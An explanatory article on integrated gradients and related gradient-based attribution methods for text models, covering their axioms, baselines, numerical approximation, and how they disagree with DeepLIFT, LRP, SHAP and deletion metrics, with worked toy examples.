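# Integrated gradients and other gradient-based attribution for text models: axioms, baselines and conflicts with other methods

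## How do gradients give each word a score?

Gradient-based attribution methods explain single outputs of a neural network. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, each measuring how much that feature contributed to the output. In a text model the features are words, and attributions are usually displayed by shading each word in the text according to its number. The methods compute these numbers from the gradient, which training also uses to adjust a network's weights, so anyone who can train a model already has the tool to compute them.

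Integrated gradients (IG) is the best-known member of the family. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed it and tested it on image recognition, chemistry, machine translation and a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. In the classifier, high scores mostly went to the words one would expect, such as "how many" for a numeric answer, but also to the name "charles", which the model had learned to treat as a sign of a yes/no question. Developers compute attributions to find such associations, but the findings are useful only if the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used, whether or not it looks plausible to a person.

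### Embeddings and the output to explain

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector that typically has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a text of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Because words are discrete, gradient methods differentiate with respect to these embeddings, whose coordinates vary continuously. The computation after the lookup is differentiable almost everywhere.

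A text model outputs many numbers, and an attribution explains one of them. A classifier has a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a generative language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, limit the explanation to one class at one time step, so a longer output needs a separate attribution for each step. The user must also choose whether to explain the logit $z_c$, the softmax probability $p_c$, or the logarithm of that probability.

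The decision changes the scores. With $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, differentiation gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j \Big).$$

When the model is nearly certain of class $c$, the sum is almost equal to $\nabla z_c$, so the bracket is close to zero. So is the gradient of $\log p_c$, which is the bracket alone. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), a paper on image attribution, uses logits to avoid this effect. But the logit of one class doesn't account for the rival classes, so a word that raises every logit by the same amount gets a positive score even though it changes no probability.

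For generated text, the log-probability is convenient because the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to that of the whole answer. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, differentiates such a sum for each option of a multiple-choice question. Some studies explain the training loss instead, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares this with explaining the top class score. The usual loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label, so a word with a positive score under the loss made that label less likely.

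### Two scores from a single gradient

Write $f$ for the chosen number. The gradient of $f$ with respect to the embedding $x_i$, written $\nabla_{x_i} f$, is a vector as long as the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which $f$ changes when one coordinate moves and everything else stays fixed. The simplest word score is the length of this vector, the gradient norm:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} \right)^2}.$$

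Some authors prefer the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes among its comparison methods. Either way, the score is never negative, so a reader cannot tell whether a word supported the output or worked against it.

A second limitation is that a gradient norm measures how much a change in the input would change the output, not how much the actual word affected it. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) call the first quantity sensitivity and the second saliency. The model may react strongly to changes at a position whose current word contributed nothing.

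Gradient times input aims at saliency. It multiplies the gradient at the input by the input embedding and sums over the dimensions:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} \, x_{ij}.$$

For a linear model, gradient times input is exactly coefficient times value, which statisticians have long used to see what drove a prediction. For a neural network, it extrapolates from the slope at the real text, assuming that the slope stays the same down to a zero vector. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, which is one reason *ABLE* uses it. Madsen and colleagues report the objection that the input is not part of the model, and that multiplying by it may make the scores less faithful. This objection seems weaker for text than for images, because embeddings, unlike pixels, are learned parameters of the model.

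A toy sentiment model for the phrase "not good" shows what the extrapolation can do. Let $a$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, let $b$ do the same for "good", and let the sentiment score be

$$f(a,b) = b - 2ab.$$

Suppose the sentiment score is $b-2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 when they are absent. "Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, and the two together score −1. The gradient is $(-2b,\ 1-2a)$, which equals $(-2,-1)$ at the input $(1,1)$. Both inputs are 1, so gradient times input also gives −2 to "not" and −1 to "good". These add up to −3, but the sentiment score fell by only 1, from 0 for the empty text to −1. The sum is too large because gradient times input counts the shared term $-2ab$ twice. Each derivative is taken with the other word fully present, so each word receives the full −2 from that term.

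### Saturation

Gradients can also err in the other direction. Saturation is a flat region of a model's output, where the gradient is near zero although the feature matters. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At the input $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and therefore gradient times input is 0 as well. But $x$ is the only variable, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

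The same thing happens in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) brightened thirty random photographs from black to full intensity and recorded the output of an image-recognition network. For most of the photographs, the score leveled off at about 20% of full intensity. The logits leveled off too, so explaining a logit instead of a probability reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one photograph of a camera, the largest gradients were to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blanked out those regions, the network's score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the pixels with the largest gradients had not mattered to the prediction.

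### Integrated gradients

Since the gradient at the input may come from a plateau, integrated gradients collects gradients on the way there. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that usually stands for missing information, such as all-zero embeddings or a row of padding tokens; the scores depend on this choice. The path from baseline to input is a straight line, and a number $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1 marks the position on it. For dimension $j$ of token $i$,

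$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}} \, d\alpha .$$

In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

By the chain rule, the slope of $f$ along the path is a sum with one term per dimension. Integrating each term over the path gives that dimension's attribution, and integrating the whole sum gives the total change in $f$, so the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This property, called completeness, is one of several axioms behind the method.

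In the "not good" example, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so both words fade in together. The score for "not" is the integral of $-2\alpha$, which is −1. The score for "good" is the integral of $1 - 2\alpha$, which is 0. Increasing "good" raises the sentiment over the first half of the path and lowers it over the second half, and the two effects cancel. The two scores add up to −1, as they should.

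The plateau of the path, where the model's output barely changes, by definition adds little to the total of the word scores, but it can still add a lot to a single word's score. Two words can have large gradients of opposite sign there, which cancel in the total but accumulate in each word's own score. People often explain the method's success by saying that the steep part of the path dominates the integral, but this isn't necessarily true for single words. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) therefore examines the flat and steep parts of the path separately.

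### Computing the integral

No one can solve the integral in closed form for an ordinary language model. Practitioners replace it with a Riemann sum, an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} \approx (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m} (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}} .$$

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the output $f$, for instance the logit of the predicted class.
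2. Look up the embeddings $x$ of the text, choose the baseline embeddings $x'$, and record $f(x)$ and $f(x')$.
3. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, form the mixture $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$, feed it to the model in place of the real embeddings, and compute the gradient of $f$ with respect to it. Most of these mixtures match no actual word, which makes them out-of-distribution inputs, unlike those in the model's training data.
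4. Average the $m$ gradients, multiply each entry by the corresponding entry of $x - x'$, and add up the products for each token.
5. Add up the token scores and compare the sum with $f(x) - f(x')$. If the two are too far apart, increase $m$ and repeat.

The last step measures the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the computed attributions and the total that completeness requires. We can calculate this gap by hand for "not good", where the formula with $m$ steps gives $-1 - 1/m$ to "not" and $-1/m$ to "good".

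| Steps | "not" | "good" | Total | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| 20 | −1.05 | −0.05 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | −1.01 | −0.01 | −1.02 | 0.02 |
| exact | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A single step evaluates the gradient only at the input itself, and with a zero baseline it reproduces gradient times input.

Sundararajan and colleagues advised in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the required total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for their highly nonlinear translation system. Later figures for language models are near the top of that range or above it. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on models with seven to eight billion parameters. The gap between the sum and the required total stopped shrinking noticeably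 at about 500 steps for Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Qwen2.5 converged more slowly and less steadily, and they used 1,000 steps for it. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations, whereas gradient times input would have needed one per text.

Part of this computation comes from the crude choice of points. The formula above evaluates the gradient at the far end of every step. For "not good", a single evaluation at the midpoint, $\alpha = ½$, would have given the exact answer $(-1, 0)$, because the gradient changes linearly along the path. More generally, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses both the points and their weights, integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly with $m$ points. To use this property, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution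 Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built a network for graph data entirely from polynomial operations. Eight points reduced the gap to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. Standard language models contain softmax and normalisation layers, which are not polynomials, so the guarantee does not cover them, though a better integration rule may still save steps.

A small gap does not prove that the individual scores are right, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the total. For $f(a,b) = a^2 - b^2$, with the same baseline and input as before, the exact scores are 1 and −1. Two steps give 1.5 and −1.5, yet the gap is zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured how large such errors can get in three small image classifiers. The gradient of these networks is constant on stretches of the path, so IG can be computed exactly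 by finding every stretch. Compared with these exact scores, the ordinary approximation was still 25 to 45% off on average, even with enough steps to pass the completeness check. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, did better with fewer samples. The percentages may not hold for language models, but the cancellation can occur in any network. A stricter test than checking the sum is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

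### From dimensions to words

IG gives one number per embedding dimension, and a single dimension means nothing to a reader. The usual remedy, which Sanyal and Ren (2021) describe in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, is to add up each word's numbers, keeping their signs. The word scores then have the same total as the dimension scores, so completeness still holds. The signed sum also fits the "not good" example, where each word had a single presence variable. If the baseline and embedding are mixed as $x'_i + a_i (x_i - x'_i)$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to the presence $a_i$ is the signed sum over that word's dimensions.

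Combining a word's attributions with a vector norm discards their signs, and the word scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Suppose a word has two dimensions with attributions 3 and −2. The signed sum is 1, whereas the L2 norm is the square root of 13, about 3.6. The norm can also change the ranking. A second word with 3 and −3 has a signed sum of 0, which is lower than the first word's, but an L2 norm of about 4.2, which is higher. Taking the mean over dimensions, another option in *A Multilingual Perspective*, divides every signed sum by the same number, so it preserves signs and order.

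*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) compares three ways of pooling plain gradients: a squared norm, the dot product with the embedding, and the sum of the gradient's entries. The sum is hard to interpret because it measures how $f$ would change if every coordinate of the embedding grew by the same amount, and that direction has no special meaning for the word.

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the pieces' scores must also be combined. Adding them with their signs again preserves completeness. Wang and Atanasova instead take absolute values first, then sum over the tokens of the answer and the pieces of each word, so that strong positive and negative influences don't cancel. This suits their purpose of picking out the five most important words, but the resulting scores don't show whether a word such as "not" counted for or against the answer.

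### Other ways to score words

Gradient methods have several competitors. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences between attribution methods to a few choices that users rarely see, including what counts as an absent feature, what the input is compared with, and which path connects the two.

Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, scores a word by the change in output when that word alone is removed or replaced. It runs the model once on the full text and once more for each word, without computing gradients.

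LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text, for example with random words masked, and fits a linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model are the scores, and a penalty sets many of them to zero.

Shapley-based methods, which come from game theory, score each word by its average effect on the output over all orders in which the words can be added to the baseline. The number of word combinations doubles with each extra word, so methods such as Kernel SHAP estimate the scores with a weighted regression on partly masked texts.

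DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the output's value back through the network layer by layer, using special rules instead of ordinary derivatives. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides each layer's relevance among the inputs to that layer.

Attention weights are the numbers a language model uses to mix information from different positions. Every forward pass produces them, so getting them takes no extra computation. Bastings and Filippova object that the weights describe a single point in the computation, where the vector at each position may already contain information from other words.

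### Measuring what deletion does

To compare methods, researchers mostly use deletion metrics: tests that remove or keep the top-scored words and measure the change in output. Let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the model predicts for text $x$, let $r$ be the top-scored words, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, defined two of the standard measures:

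$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r).$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing important words should hurt the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly sustain it. (The formula for comprehensiveness in Sanyal and Ren's appendix has the opposite sign, but their results follow the original convention.) The log-odds score measures how the probability of the prediction changes when padding replaces the top words. It is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, averaged over texts, and lower is better. Despite its name, it uses a ratio of probabilities, not odds.

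All three measures need a cut-off. Sanyal and Ren take the top 20% of words, and DeYoung and colleagues take as many as human annotators marked on average in the same dataset. DeYoung and colleagues also average over several cut-offs to depend less on any one, removing or keeping the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn. They call the result AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve", a name borrowed from earlier tests that deleted pixels from images.

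For "not good", suppose the model predicts "negative" with probability $1/(1+e^{f})$, which is 0.73 at $f = -1$. Both IG and gradient times input rank "not" as the word that contributed most to this prediction. Deleting it leaves "good", with $f = 1$, and the probability drops to 0.27, so comprehensiveness is 0.46 and the log-odds score is −1. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.23. The two methods get the same results on these metrics, even though IG's scores add up to −1 and those of gradient times input add up to −3, because deletion metrics depend only on how the scores rank the words. The shortened texts may also be out-of-distribution, which makes a drop in probability harder to interpret.

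On real classifiers, the orders differ. Sanyal and Ren tested three models that were common in 2021 (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on three collections of film reviews. On log-odds, IG beat gradient times input in seven of the nine pairings of model and collection, often by a wide margin, such as −0.950 against −0.402 for DistilBERT on the Stanford sentiment data. Gradient times input did better in the other two, both with BERT, scoring −0.731 against −0.641 on one collection and −0.801 against −0.789 on another.

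## Which axioms does integrated gradients satisfy, and what do they mean for text?

When deleting a word lowers a model's output, the cause may be the missing word or the unfamiliar shortened text. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish these causes, or distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. They therefore wrote down axioms, properties that any sensible attribution method should have, and looked for a method that provably satisfies them.

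The axioms apply to inputs that are lists of real numbers. A text of $n$ tokens with $d$-dimensional embeddings is a list of $N = nd$ numbers, so let $x_k$ now stand for the $k$-th of these numbers rather than a token's whole embedding. Let $A_k(x, x', f)$ be the score of $x_k$ for output $f$, input $x$ and baseline $x'$.

| Axiom | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | $x$ and $x'$ differ only in coordinate $k$, and $f(x) \neq f(x')$ | $A_k(x, x', f) \neq 0$ |
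| Sensitivity(b), or dummy | $f$ does not depend on coordinate $k$ | $A_k(x, x', f) = 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | $f(y) = g(y)$ for every real vector $y$ | $A_k(x, x', f) = A_k(x, x', g)$ for all $k$ |
| Completeness | none | $\sum_k A_k(x, x', f) = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Linearity | $h = \lambda f + \mu g$ | $A_k(x, x', h) = \lambda A_k(x, x', f) + \mu A_k(x, x', g)$ |
| Symmetry preservation | swapping coordinates $i$ and $j$ never changes $f$; $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$ | $A_i(x, x', f) = A_j(x, x', f)$ |

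### Why integrated gradients satisfies them

The IG formula multiplies $x_k - x'_k$ by the average of $\partial f / \partial x_k$ along the straight line from baseline to input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives three of the axioms directly from this formula. Implementation invariance holds because two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives, however different their layers are. Linearity holds because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, and the same is true of integrals. The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any coordinate that $f$ ignores, and it holds because the derivative with respect to that coordinate is zero everywhere, so its integral is also zero.

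Linearity is the most practical of these axioms for text. Subtracting the scores for the "negative" logit from those for the "positive" logit gives the scores for the difference between the logits, without computing new gradients. These scores show what favored one class over the other. Using a norm to combine the scores of a word's embedding dimensions breaks linearity. The word then gets the same positive score for $f$ and $-f$, but the two scores should cancel because the functions sum to zero.

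Symmetry preservation requires that two features the function treats interchangeably, such as $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$, get equal scores when they have the same baseline value and the same input value. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because two such features stay equal along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The function has the same slope in both directions at every point on that line, so the two integrals are equal. A path that raised one feature before the other could give them different scores. The scores can also differ when the baseline values differ. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey calculate scores of ½ and ½ from the baseline $(0,0)$, but 0 and 1 from the baseline $(1,0)$.

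The proof of completeness does not need a straight line. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any piecewise smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, and give coordinate $k$ the score

$$A_k^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, \gamma_k'(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

On the straight line, $\gamma_k'(\alpha) = x_k - x'_k$, and this score is IG. Adding up the coordinates gives

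$$\sum_k A_k^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big) \cdot \gamma'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha = f(x) - f(x').$$

The second equality follows from the chain rule and the third from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Together they give the fundamental theorem for line integrals. The total depends only on the two endpoints, but how it is divided among the coordinates depends on the path.

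The proof assumes that $f$ has a derivative at almost every point of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that $f$ has a derivative almost everywhere in the input space, but a line has no volume in that space, so $f$ can lack a derivative along the whole path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The two inputs are equal at every point of this path, so the function has no derivative there and IG is undefined.

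Software returns a number anyway, usually by setting the slope of ReLU at zero to zero. Two implementations of the same function then receive different scores: writing the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives $(0, 1)$, and writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives $(1, 0)$. A classifier that takes the maximum over word positions and ignores word order has such ties whenever a word occurs twice. Networks with smooth activation functions don't have this problem.

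### Completeness does not imply sensitivity(a) for every path

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, the whole change in the output must go to that feature. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) corrected this in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noting that the argument also needs the premise that features with the same value in input and baseline score zero. IG satisfies this premise because of the factor $x_k - x'_k$. Any method with a monotone path, on which no coordinate reverses direction, also satisfies it, because a coordinate that starts and ends at the same value never moves. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) includes the premise in its proof, under the name "missingness", while Sarpong and Commey repeat the original argument without it.

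A path method can fail sensitivity(a) if its path doubles back. Suppose the text is the single word "good", the baseline is the empty text, and the output is $b(1 - a)$, where $a$ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the same for "good". If the path adds "not", then adds "good", and finally removes "not", the output stays at 0 until the last step and then rises to 1. The method therefore gives "not" a score of 1, even though it appears in neither the text nor the baseline, and gives "good" a score of 0. These scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but sensitivity(a) fails because the text and baseline differ only in "good", which gets no credit.

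### Methods that break the axioms

Plain gradients and gradient times input fail sensitivity(a) because of saturation. In the network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, for example, both give the only variable a score of zero when $x > 1$. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME can fail too, since its altered copies of the input may all lie within the flat region. This objection is weaker for text, where LIME removes whole words instead of making small numerical changes.

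Guided backpropagation, a method from image recognition, changes how the gradient travels backward through a ReLU. The signal passes only if the unit is active and the signal itself is positive. Sundararajan and colleagues test this rule on the network

$$u(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

With $x_1$ fixed at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But $x_2$ enters with a minus sign, so the signal that reaches its ReLU is never positive, and the rule blocks it. This gives $x_2$ a score of zero, which violates sensitivity(a). In a sentiment model, the same rule could hide words that count against the predicted class.

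DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid saturation by working with differences or shares instead of slopes, but they fail implementation invariance. To show this, Sundararajan and colleagues compare $u$ with a second network,

$$v(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1 < 1$. Neither is positive there, so both networks return 0, and $u$ and $v$ are therefore the same function. The output is 1 at the input $(3, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$. Along the straight line $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ from baseline to input, the function is flat up to $\alpha = ½$ and then has the gradient $(1, -1)$. IG therefore gives $x_1$ a score of $3 \times ½ = 1.5$ and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 for both networks.

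DeepLIFT replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in what enters it, both measured between baseline and input. In $u$, the inner sum goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. Both inner ReLUs have a ratio of 1. The scores are therefore $3 \times ½ = 1.5$ and −0.5, the same as IG. In $v$, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises by 2 while $x_1$ rises by 3, so its ratio is ⅔, and the outer ReLU has a ratio of 1. The scores are $3 \times ⅔ = 2$ and −1.

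Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output in proportion to what each input adds to a sum. The basic rule in Sarpong and Commey's survey gives no share to constants such as the −1 in $u$. The two inputs add 3 and −1 to the sum in $u$, so they get 3/2 and −1/2 of the output. In $v$ they add 2 and −1, and get those same amounts. If constants are given a share, the result is 3 and −1 for both networks, the same as gradient times input. That version is invariant here, but its scores add up to 2 although the output changed by 1.

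| Method | Scores in $u$ | Scores in $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, no share for constants | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule. Multiplying derivatives layer by layer gives the derivative of the whole network, but multiplying ratios of differences does not generally give the ratio for the whole network. The ratios do multiply correctly in a chain of one-variable functions, because the intermediate differences cancel. They can fail to do so when several inputs meet in one unit. Each input's share then depends on intermediate values that can't be observed from outside the network, such as the inner sum at the baseline, which is −1 in $u$ and 0 in $v$. Since a large network usually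 has more parameters than its function requires, two training runs could produce different implementations of the same function, and a developer would get different explanations for identical behavior.

DeepLIFT also fails the dummy axiom. The function $u - v$ is 0 for every input, so neither feature affects it, but DeepLIFT gives them scores of −0.5 and 0.5 when a network computes $u$ and $v$ and then subtracts them. Sarpong and Commey say that DeepLIFT satisfies the dummy axiom and, in one of two tables, that it satisfies implementation invariance under the same rule used here. This example contradicts both claims.

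### Conditions that texts rarely meet

Most of the axioms are conditional, and ordinary texts seldom meet the conditions. Sensitivity(a) applies when the input and baseline differ in a single number, but a text differs from an all-zero baseline in almost every embedding coordinate. IG does satisfy a word-level version of this axiom. If the text and baseline differ in only one word, the signed sum of the attributions over that word's embedding dimensions equals the entire change in the output.

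This guarantee no longer holds when two words differ from the baseline. In the model $b - 2ab$ for "not good", where $a$ and $b$ mark the presence of "not" and "good", IG gives "good" a score of 0, but deleting "good" changes the sentiment from −1 to 0. The axioms allow this because the baseline lacks both words. An IG score of zero is therefore not evidence that deleting the word would leave the prediction unchanged.

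The dummy axiom applies when changing a coordinate never affects the output, whatever real values the inputs take. In a trained language model, practically every embedding coordinate affects the output somewhere, so the axiom doesn't guarantee a score of zero for a comma that never changes a prediction. Symmetry preservation hardly ever applies either, because word order matters in language models and swapping two tokens usually changes the output at least slightly. Two occurrences of the same word can therefore have different scores without violating the axiom, and they often should.

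A method that divides $f(x) - f(x')$ equally among all the coordinates is useless, but it satisfies every axiom here except dummy. It is complete, linear, symmetry-preserving and implementation-invariant. It also satisfies sensitivity(a), because every coordinate gets a non-zero score whenever the output has changed. Dummy applies only to coordinates the model ignores, so it can't exclude the method for a model that uses every coordinate. Uniqueness theorems avoid this problem by requiring the axioms to hold for all functions, not only for the model in question.

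### Models that agree on every text

Implementation invariance applies only when the two functions agree at every real vector. Texts correspond to very few of these vectors. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, but each is an isolated point in a continuous space, and the path of integrated gradients runs through the space between these points.

The "not good" example is small enough to work out the consequence exactly. Compare the two models

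$$f(a,b) = b - 2ab, \qquad g(a,b) = b - 2a^2 b .$$

In an actual text $a$ is either 0 or 1, so $a^2 = a$ and the models agree on all four texts: the empty one, "not", "good" and "not good". On the path $(\alpha, \alpha)$, however, the gradient of $g$ is $(-4\alpha^2,\ 1 - 2\alpha^2)$, which differs from that of $f$. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives scores unlike the familiar ones for $f$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(f) = (-1,\ 0), \qquad \mathrm{IG}(g) = \left(-\tfrac{4}{3},\ \tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

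Both pairs add up to −1, but "good" is neutral in the first and positive in the second. No experiment with real texts could distinguish the two models.

This does not contradict implementation invariance, because $f$ and $g$ are different functions of real numbers. With "good" fully present and "not" at half strength, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is ½. The axiom guarantees identical attributions only for models that give the same output at every real vector, so attributions can still differ between models whose outputs differ only at vectors that no text can produce.

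The disagreement can be as large as one likes. The function $ab(1-a)$ is 0 on all four texts, and its IG scores are −1/6 and 1/6. By linearity, adding $c$ times this function to $f$ changes the scores to

$$\left(-1 - \tfrac{c}{6},\ \tfrac{c}{6}\right)$$

and leaves the output for every text as it was. The model $g$ is the case $c = 2$. With $c = -6$, the scores are 0 for "not" and −1 for "good", the reverse of the original result. A suitable $c$ gives "good" any score whatever, and completeness only forces "not" to make up the difference.

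So for texts, IG has the same fault that $u$ and $v$ revealed in DeepLIFT for real-valued inputs. DeepLIFT's scores depend on values inside the network that the function does not determine, and IG's depend on the model's outputs between embeddings, which its behavior on texts does not determine. The argument also applies to full-size models, since a smooth function can be zero at finitely many points and take almost any value elsewhere. How much this matters for those models is an empirical question. Training may well favor functions that change gradually between embeddings, which would keep $c$ small, but training on text never evaluates the output at the points in between.

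Methods that only remove or insert whole words evaluate $f$ and $g$ only on the four texts, so they must give both the same attributions. Using paths that stay closer to real words only partly fixes the problem, because the gradient at a word's embedding still depends on the function's values at the vectors around it.

### What happens when a classifier is trained twice

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested a practical counterpart of implementation invariance. They added classification layers to BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller distilled version of each, then trained every model twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the added layers. They used four datasets (financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, complete film reviews and short biographies), for sixteen pairs of model and dataset.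 When both versions of a model predicted the same class for a text, they compared the highest-scoring quarter of tokens from each version.

They measured overlap as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For IG, the overlap averaged 56% and ranged from 35% to 82%. An overlap of 56% means that roughly seven in ten tokens on one list are also on the other. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 14%. The average was 68% for plain gradients and 65% for Kernel SHAP.

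Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model with a copy whose added layers were untrained and had random values. The overlap was still 50% for IG, against 29% for Kernel SHAP. This is more worrying for IG than the first comparison, because much of the agreement between two trained models may come from the pretrained part they share rather than from what they learned about headlines or reviews.

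None of this refutes the proof of implementation invariance. Zafar and colleagues call their pairs functionally equivalent because they give the same label to the vast majority of texts, but such models can still assign different probabilities, and they can differ even more at points between embeddings. They may also rely on different words. The researchers suggest redundancy as one cause of the mismatch, since a favorable review often praises the film several times. If one model relies on "superb" and the other on "moving", their scores should differ. The experiment cannot separate such real differences from those that, as with $f$ and $g$, exist only at points that correspond to no text. The researchers also pooled each token's scores with an L2 norm, so the figures may not hold for signed sums.

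Two models seem to agree somewhat more on scores for whole sentences than on scores for tokens. In *More Than Words* (2021), a follow-up with the same kind of paired models, this was true in most comparisons, including most of those with IG. In one comparison, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases. But a short review has only a few sentences, so its top quarter may be a single sentence, which two models can easily agree on.

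*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) ran a similar test on ten BERT models from different random starts. Its own method, ALTI, which tracks how the layers mix information from different tokens, gave more consistent scores than gradient-based methods. This favors ALTI only if its scores are also faithful, since a method that ranked words by length would give the same ranking for all ten models.

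## Do the axioms single out integrated gradients?

Economists used the formula behind integrated gradients long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Suppose several towns share a water system, and $F(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the cost of supplying the amounts they demand. The Aumann–Shapley rule increases all the demands from zero in proportion and charges each town, per unit of water, its average marginal cost along the way. A town's total charge is its IG score with a baseline of zero. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) credits the rule to Billera, Heath and Raanan, who derived it from Aumann and Shapley's theory of games with a continuum of players.

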